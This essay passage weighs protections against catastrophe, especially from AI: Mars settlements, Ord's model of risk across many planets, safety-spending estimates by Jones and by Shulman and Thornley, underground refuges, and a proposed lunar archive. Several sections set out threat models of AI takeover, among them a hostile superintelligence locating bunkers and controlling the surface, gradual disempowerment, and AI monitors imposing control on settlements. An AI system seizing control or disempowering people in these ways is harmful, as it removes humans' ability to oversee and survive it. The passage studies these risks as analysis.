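SpaceX plans to send Tesla robots ahead of people to build habitats, install power systems, extract water and make oxygen and rocket fuel, RTTNews reports. Satellites would provide computing power for the AI that runs the robots. Musk has also told investors that he wants satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

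Machines that could build copies of themselves would do the most to speed up settlement. If a 100-tonne factory could double its size each year using local materials, it would exceed 100,000 tonnes in ten years without further cargo. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that this kind of growth makes rapid space industry possible. He also points out that the machines would need AI capable enough to run them but constrained so that it could do no wider harm.

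That condition is hard to meet if the settlement is meant as a refuge from AI. A narrow system that operates a drill or an oxygen plant poses little danger of takeover, and settlers could use many such systems. But AI able to design, build and repair a whole industrial economy without people would already be close to transformative AI. If Mars can't become self-sustaining without it, the settlement can't be ready before the technology it is meant to protect against arrives. Garrett calls it ironic that AI will probably be a key tool for reaching other planets.

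A space settlement would be easiest to build once people had AI that was both very capable and safe, but by then they would have much less need to escape from AI. The settlement could still protect them from other disasters and help later generations reach other stars.

### Why spreading to the stars could add risk

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that expansion would eventually make humanity less safe. Settling many stars would protect people even from an exploding star, but some disasters, such as self-replicating machines that hunt for life, vacuum collapse, or a superintelligence built to destroy, might spread across the whole galaxy. A single settlement could start such a disaster, so each new settlement would add to the risk.

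In a comment on the post, Ord offers a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors resettle any planet that falls, so humanity ends only if all n planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. For small numbers of planets, the risk per century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

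| Planets | Risk to humanity per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The earlier redundancy calculation held the common-cause risk constant, so adding worlds could never raise the total risk. Here the common-cause risk grows with the number of worlds, and the safest number is six. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, and the safest number depends heavily on them. If each world instead had a 0.1% chance per century of building an AI that destroyed everyone, three worlds would be safest, with a total risk of about 0.4%. With 100 worlds the risk would be about 9.5%, nearly as high as with one.

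#### How long until somebody starts one?

The physician John Sotos devised a formula for a similar danger on Earth. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers E people or groups who could each end civilisation, with a chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody has done it after y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, so the half-life, the time by which the odds of survival fall to even, is about

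ln 2/(E × P).

He estimated E for biotechnology by counting scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. If each had a one-in-100-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the half-life would be about 390 years.

We can use the same formula for a galaxy if we assume that one trigger would destroy every settlement. An alternative version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* mentions potentially hundreds of thousands of independent actors. If each of 100,000 actors had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off the trigger, the half-life would be about 7,000 years. The table gives other illustrative cases.

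| Independent actors | Yearly chance of one in a billion each | Yearly chance of one in a trillion each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 million years | 693 billion years |
| 1,000 | 693,000 years | 693 million years |
| 100,000 | 6,900 years | 6.9 million years |
| 100 million | 6.9 years | 6,900 years |

These are times until someone starts a disaster, not until everyone is dead. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant settlements could survive for a long time after the disaster starts.

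The most reckless actor can matter more than all the others combined, so good average behaviour offers little protection. If one actor with a 1% yearly chance joined the 100,000 careful ones, the half-life would fall from 7,000 years to less than 70.

Sotos himself says that researchers should model each planet separately, because one attack would not normally kill people on all of them. The galactic result depends on whether any disaster could kill people on every planet. If there is a 30% chance that physics allows no such disaster, humanity has at least a 30% chance of avoiding this danger forever, however many worlds it settles. JordanStone puts the chance that vacuum collapse is possible at 50%. Lukas Finnveden objects in a comment that this figure comes from a survey question about whether collapse could happen in principle, and that the survey gave a much lower probability that anyone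 could cause it. JordanStone has since said that the "probably" in his title means just over 50%.

### War, tyranny and control between worlds

In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney argues that expansion into space makes existential catastrophe more likely, partly through war and tyranny. As JordanStone recalls the argument, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because its culture would grow apart from Earth's and Earth could no longer control what it did.

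A settlement has to be independent to serve as a backup, but independence also makes it harder to restrain. If governments on Earth agreed to stop building superintelligence, settlers on Mars could continue. Those governments would then have to trust the settlers, inspect them from a great distance or threaten them. Tyranny could also be easier to maintain in a sealed city, where whoever controls the air can punish any rebellion. People might accept that kind of rule out of fear of other worlds.

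Distance would offer some protection. Rendall argues that far-off neighbours have less to fight over and more time to prepare, and both points apply even more strongly between stars. Machines travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 100 years to reach a system ten light years away, while a warning sent at light speed would take ten. Vacuum collapse would arrive without warning because it would spread at the speed of light.

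A disaster moving at light speed could still catch ships that leave in opposite directions at nearly light speed. One commenter suggested that such ships could get permanently out of each other's reach, but another pointed out that two ships each travelling at 70% of light speed separate at only about 94% of it, as either crew would measure it. The expansion of the universe would eventually isolate distant groups of galaxies, but only after many billions of years.

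People also disagree about whether defenders would win. Finnveden thinks they probably would, since distant targets can dodge a concentrated attack. JordanStone replies that a machine able to study a defence and redesign itself would eventually find a way through. Another commenter, Aviel Parrack, points out that strong defences would also protect cruel societies, so nobody could stop a distant world from torturing its people.

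#### Rules for a galaxy

JordanStone sets six conditions for a government that could prevent these disasters. It would have to:

- spread at least as fast as people do;
- be impossible to overthrow or avoid;
- know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering;
- see anyone who was following one;
- have the power to stop them;
- bring any alien civilisations into the system or work with them.

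He admits this practically describes God, and thinks it might require a superintelligence. Other commenters expect a simpler version to work, in which AI monitors travel with settlers and stop them from doing anything forbidden. But such monitors could impose a "world in chains" on every settlement at once, so people would have to solve alignment before relying on them.

Ord suggests less drastic limits. Settlements could share a constitution that bans advanced weapons and hostile acts, and most could lack the technology to cause a galactic disaster. Some might contain only robots collecting energy, and others might be simple societies or virtual worlds whose inhabitants could not affect anything outside. Without such limits, keeping the total risk at 1% a century across 100 billion settled systems would require each system to pose a risk of no more than 1 in 10 trillion a century.

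JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out such rules. *Astronomical Waste* implies that humanity would lose little by waiting a few centuries if it was reasonably safe in the meantime. A ban might also still work if some people broke it early, because he expects the first starships to be slow enough for later ones to overtake. People could then still offer the early settlers a place in a common system, though the settlers might refuse and be hard to dislodge.

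## Protection on Earth: safety spending, refuges and stores of knowledge

A city on Mars would take decades to build, but people can start protecting themselves on Earth now. They can fund work that makes AI safer, build refuges where a small group could outlast a disaster, and store the knowledge survivors would need.

### How much safety is worth

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens, and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. At the usual US value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year to remove it.

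Jones compares spending on AI safety with the US response to Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, and society spends far less on reducing that risk.

In his model, a typical person divides an income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. The risk of extinction comes once, at the end of a period of several years. The person maximises

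u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the person's remaining life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value by 1% a year. Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α measures how quickly it does so.

Nobody has measured φ or α. In the baseline case, Jones sets the risk at 1% over ten years and assumes that spending could remove up to half of it. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it, and so on.

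On these assumptions, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP and would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
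| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The simulations gave no weight to future generations.

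To count descendants, he adds as many future people as there are people alive today. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This raises the average recommendation to 18.4%, and the share of simulations that support spending at least 1% to 84%. Allowing a risk of up to 10%, without counting descendants, has a similar effect, raising the average to 20.7%. Someone who cares only about people alive today but thinks AI is more dangerous could therefore support as much spending as someone who also cares about future people.

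#### Why the percentages look too high

The baseline recommendation is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Removing the avoidable half of a 1% risk would be worth $50,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 9% of average US consumption. Yet the recommended spending is 15.8% of consumption a year, and it would remove only part of that avoidable risk. The equations include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one year.

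If we count the cost every year and keep his other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a 10% risk, the chance Hinton gives for AI killing everyone within a decade, the best amount in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. If future generations count as they do in the table, spending about 5% of GDP a year is justified even at a 1% risk.

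Spending 1% of GDP is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1%, people have some concern for their descendants, or safety work is more effective than the baseline assumes. The baseline assumption is quite pessimistic: spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would reduce the risk by only 0.005 percentage points. A government that funded the most promising projects first might do much better.

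### What governments could buy

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of projects instead of a formula. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over the next century of a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% over the next ten years. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

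The table shows what they would have the US government buy.

| Project | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176 billion |
| A national network to detect new diseases in wastewater and waterways | $122 billion |
| Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
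| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The total cost is about $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow for $400 billion. They expect these projects to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the projects would be worth funding even if only the benefits to those people counted.

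These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation but only about 3% of the spending. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. It would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, research on how those systems work, and the design of rules and institutions to govern them.

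The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how much these projects would achieve. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. They also treat Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, although it includes outcomes that most people might survive. If only half of the AI catastrophes prevented would have been that deadly, the AI money would need to prevent twice as many, which is still only about 1 in 32,000.

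Safety research also has to reach the companies that build AI, and they may ignore it if it slows them down. Shulman and Thornley warn that competing companies and countries may cut corners, and that whoever most underestimates the danger is most likely to deploy a system first. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Governments might also need to make safety standards compulsory.

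#### How much people spend now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. Their figure relies on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million worldwide in 2020, so it is probably out of date. The AI part of their plan would cost up to $1 billion a year. Most of Jones's simulations support spending one per cent of US GDP, which is about $280 billion a year.

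Even if actual spending were ten times their estimate, it would be less than half a per cent of that $280 billion. Raising spending to $280 billion within a few years would probably waste a great deal of money, because there are few trained safety researchers and many of the problems are poorly understood. The smaller budget is easier to justify, since only a few projects need to work.

Few people have a personal reason to campaign for this spending, because each campaigner bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Countries have a similar problem. By the cautious calculation, a project that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for several countries that shared the cost.

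### Who would pay for a refuge?

A refuge is a well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a global catastrophe and then help rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Refuges do little for them because almost everyone who paid for one would be outside it when the disaster came.

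Suppose a government spent $16.5 billion over ten years on refuges for 10,000 people. With a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe in that time, the refuges would save at most 185 lives in expectation, at a cost of about $89 million each, which is more than US agencies would normally accept for a safety measure. But if those 10,000 people were the only survivors, they would make the difference between extinction and a chance of recovery, so the refuges are worth the money only if one values humanity's continued existence.

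Many people do care to some extent. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons as well as for their own benefit. The US Department of Justice set a precedent in its rules on disabled access, when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, or $16.5 billion over a decade.

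Public support might grow if people thought more about the future. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% among those asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to imagine that future life would be much better than life today. But the respondents didn't have to spend any money, so their answers don't show that people would pay.

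Shulman and Thornley oppose spending much more on safety than citizens want. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject this, and the extra spending would achieve little if the government had already funded the best projects.

### How refuges would work

The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed in 2015 that some people should live permanently in isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges, mainly as protection against disasters that nobody has foreseen. Their isolation might protect them even from an unknown danger, against which nobody can design a vaccine or a treaty.

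People have to be inside a refuge before the danger reaches them. They could enter a fallout shelter after a warning of nuclear war, but an engineered disease might infect them before anyone noticed it. A refuge against disease would therefore need a permanent crew, and replacements would have to quarantine before joining. The crew would also need to live together for months or years without serious conflict.

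Also in 2015, Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra set a stricter standard of isolation, which they called surface independence. A surface-independent refuge can keep running whatever happens on the Earth's surface, including to the air. It could be underground, underwater or in space. A deep shelter on Earth could therefore provide some of the isolation of a Mars settlement without the journey, and its occupants could eventually walk outside and farm.

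Cheaper places already offer partial protection. Remote islands can close their ports during a pandemic, and some have enough farmland to feed themselves. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own air and fresh water, so its crew can stay submerged until the food runs low, usually after several months. But the crew would be poorly suited to restarting civilisation, because it would be small and probably include no farmers.

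Food reserves are practical for a small group but hard to provide for everyone. One person needs about 220 kilograms of dry grain a year. A refuge for 10,000 people would need about 11,000 tonnes to last five years, while feeding the whole world for one year would take nearly 1.8 billion tonnes. Large reserves would still save many lives after a nuclear war, and unlike refuges they would help ordinary people. They would also give survivors more of the time that Rodriguez thinks they would need to learn farming.

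Beckstead, who also examined refuges in 2015, was less enthusiastic. Military and private bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. A new refuge would prevent extinction only if a disaster killed everyone outside it but spared the people inside. If a few thousand people would have survived elsewhere, the refuge might speed up the recovery, but humanity would have survived without it.

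### Which AI disasters could a refuge survive?

Refuges would be most useful against an AI-designed pandemic. If their occupants had an even chance of surviving such a disease and rebuilding, refuges would halve the 2% chance of extinction that experts gave in the 2008 survey. The occupants would need a vaccine or a way to tell when it was safe to come out, because some diseases could persist in animals.

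Refuges could also help after a nuclear war that AI had started or made worse. The main threats outside would be fallout, cold and hunger, all of which lessen with time. Planners could design a shelter for these dangers and estimate how much food it would need.

If an AI-run economy stopped working, the most useful refuge might be an ordinary, unfortified town that kept its own farms, simple power supply and older machines. Its residents could teach other survivors skills that most people had lost, if they had practised them before the collapse. But hungry neighbours might overwhelm a town without defences in the first weeks.

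Under gradual disempowerment, there is no clear moment when people should enter a refuge and seal it. Those inside might keep running their own affairs, but everyone outside would lose control of theirs. If AI-run companies or governments eventually tried to take the refuge's land or energy, its owners might have no legal or political power left to stop them.

A hostile superintelligence would be the hardest threat to survive. It could find a bunker from construction records, supply orders or heat, and could reach it without crossing space. Even if it ignored the occupants, they could not wait for the danger to pass, because the AI would still control the surface when their food ran out. A refuge could help only if the AI stopped working, moved away or left people alone once they came out.

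### A library on the Moon

In December 2026 Musk proposed a different kind of backup, which would gather as much human knowledge as possible and keep copies on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He was speaking to the journalist Liel Leibovitz in the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet Studios series, released on 1 December, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra*. Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* reports that he named natural disaster, world war and a rogue superintelligence as possible causes of a new dark age.

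Musk gave no budget or date, and reports disagree about whether he said how to store the information. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) describes text engraved by laser on stone or other durable materials, while Clubic's *Elon Musk veut créer une "sauvegarde" du savoir humain sur la Lune* says he gave no details. People could read engraved text without electricity or a compatible computer, and an AI that had corrupted the world's digital records could not alter it remotely.

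An archive could preserve facts and designs that would take generations to rediscover. It would have to start with simple instructions that people could follow with few tools. It would also need pictures and a guide to its languages, since its readers might live centuries later. After an AI disaster, an accurate account of what went wrong might help readers avoid repeating it.

A store of knowledge could not bring back tools, spare food, easily accessible coal or trust between people, and it could not fully replace teachers. Musk's own example, the fall of Rome, illustrates the problem. Clubic points out that innovation continued after the empire fell, although western Europe lost some skills. Written instructions might have kept Roman concrete in use, but builders would still have needed the right materials, practice and paying customers.

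The location is a bigger problem, because people who had lost the ability to build engines could not fetch a library from the Moon. An automatic station could transmit the contents to Earth, but it would have to keep working until somebody built a receiver. Settlers could bring the information back, but they would have technical knowledge of their own. For most collapses, many copies in dry, remote places on Earth would be cheaper and far more useful. A copy in space would add protection mainly if a disaster destroyed every copy on Earth but left people able to use the surviving one.

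Rodriguez guesses that surviving knowledge would at most double the speed of a second industrial revolution. Ordinary libraries would provide some of that gain, so a special archive would add only the rest. An archive would matter more if AI had designed most of the machines people used and nobody had written down older methods in a form beginners could follow.

### Comparing the remedies

Safety work aims to prevent a catastrophe, refuges and settlements help some people survive it, and archives speed up recovery. The table compares them as protection against AI. Some costs are budgets and others are rough calculations, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

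| Remedy | Main purpose | Cost | Time needed | Use against a hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | Prevention | Up to $10 billion over ten years in Shulman and Thornley's plan | Can start now, but may not succeed in time | Potentially high |
| Refuges on Earth | Survival | $16.5 billion over ten years in the example | Years | Low |
| Archives on Earth | Recovery | Probably far less than refuges | Years or less | Almost none |
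| Archive on the Moon | Recovery | Over $900,000 a tonne just to reach space | Depends on Moon landings | Almost none |
| Self-sustaining settlement | Survival and recovery | About $1 trillion for launches in the example below | 2045–2055 by Musk's estimate | Low |

An engineering professor quoted by Clubic gave the price of reaching space. The settlement's cost is that price applied to the earlier example of 11,000 Starship launches, including refuelling flights, at 100 tonnes each. If Starship cut the price by 90%, the launches would cost about $100 billion, not counting the habitats, factories and decades of support.

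Prevention is also the only remedy in the table that protects most people now alive. In an earlier illustration, a Mars settlement lowered the chance of a hostile superintelligence causing human extinction from 5% to 4.5%. Safety work that made such an attack a tenth less likely would achieve the same reduction, and would also save the people on Earth whenever it prevented an attack. A pause would count as prevention too if it gave researchers time to do that work.

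Each remedy reduces risk by less when the others are already working. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove half a percentage point, as would a detection network that halved the second. But once the laboratories were safer, the network would remove only another quarter of a point. Refuges are likewise worth less when prevention works well.

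Refuges and archives are worth more when prevention might fail completely, which is a realistic worry with AI. Some spending on them therefore makes sense even for someone who expects most of the reduction in risk to come from safety research. In a pandemic or a nuclear winter, shelters and food reserves could provide much of the protection that a space settlement would, and they could be ready decades earlier. A settlement would protect people better if the Earth's surface stayed deadly for longer than the refuges could support themselves.
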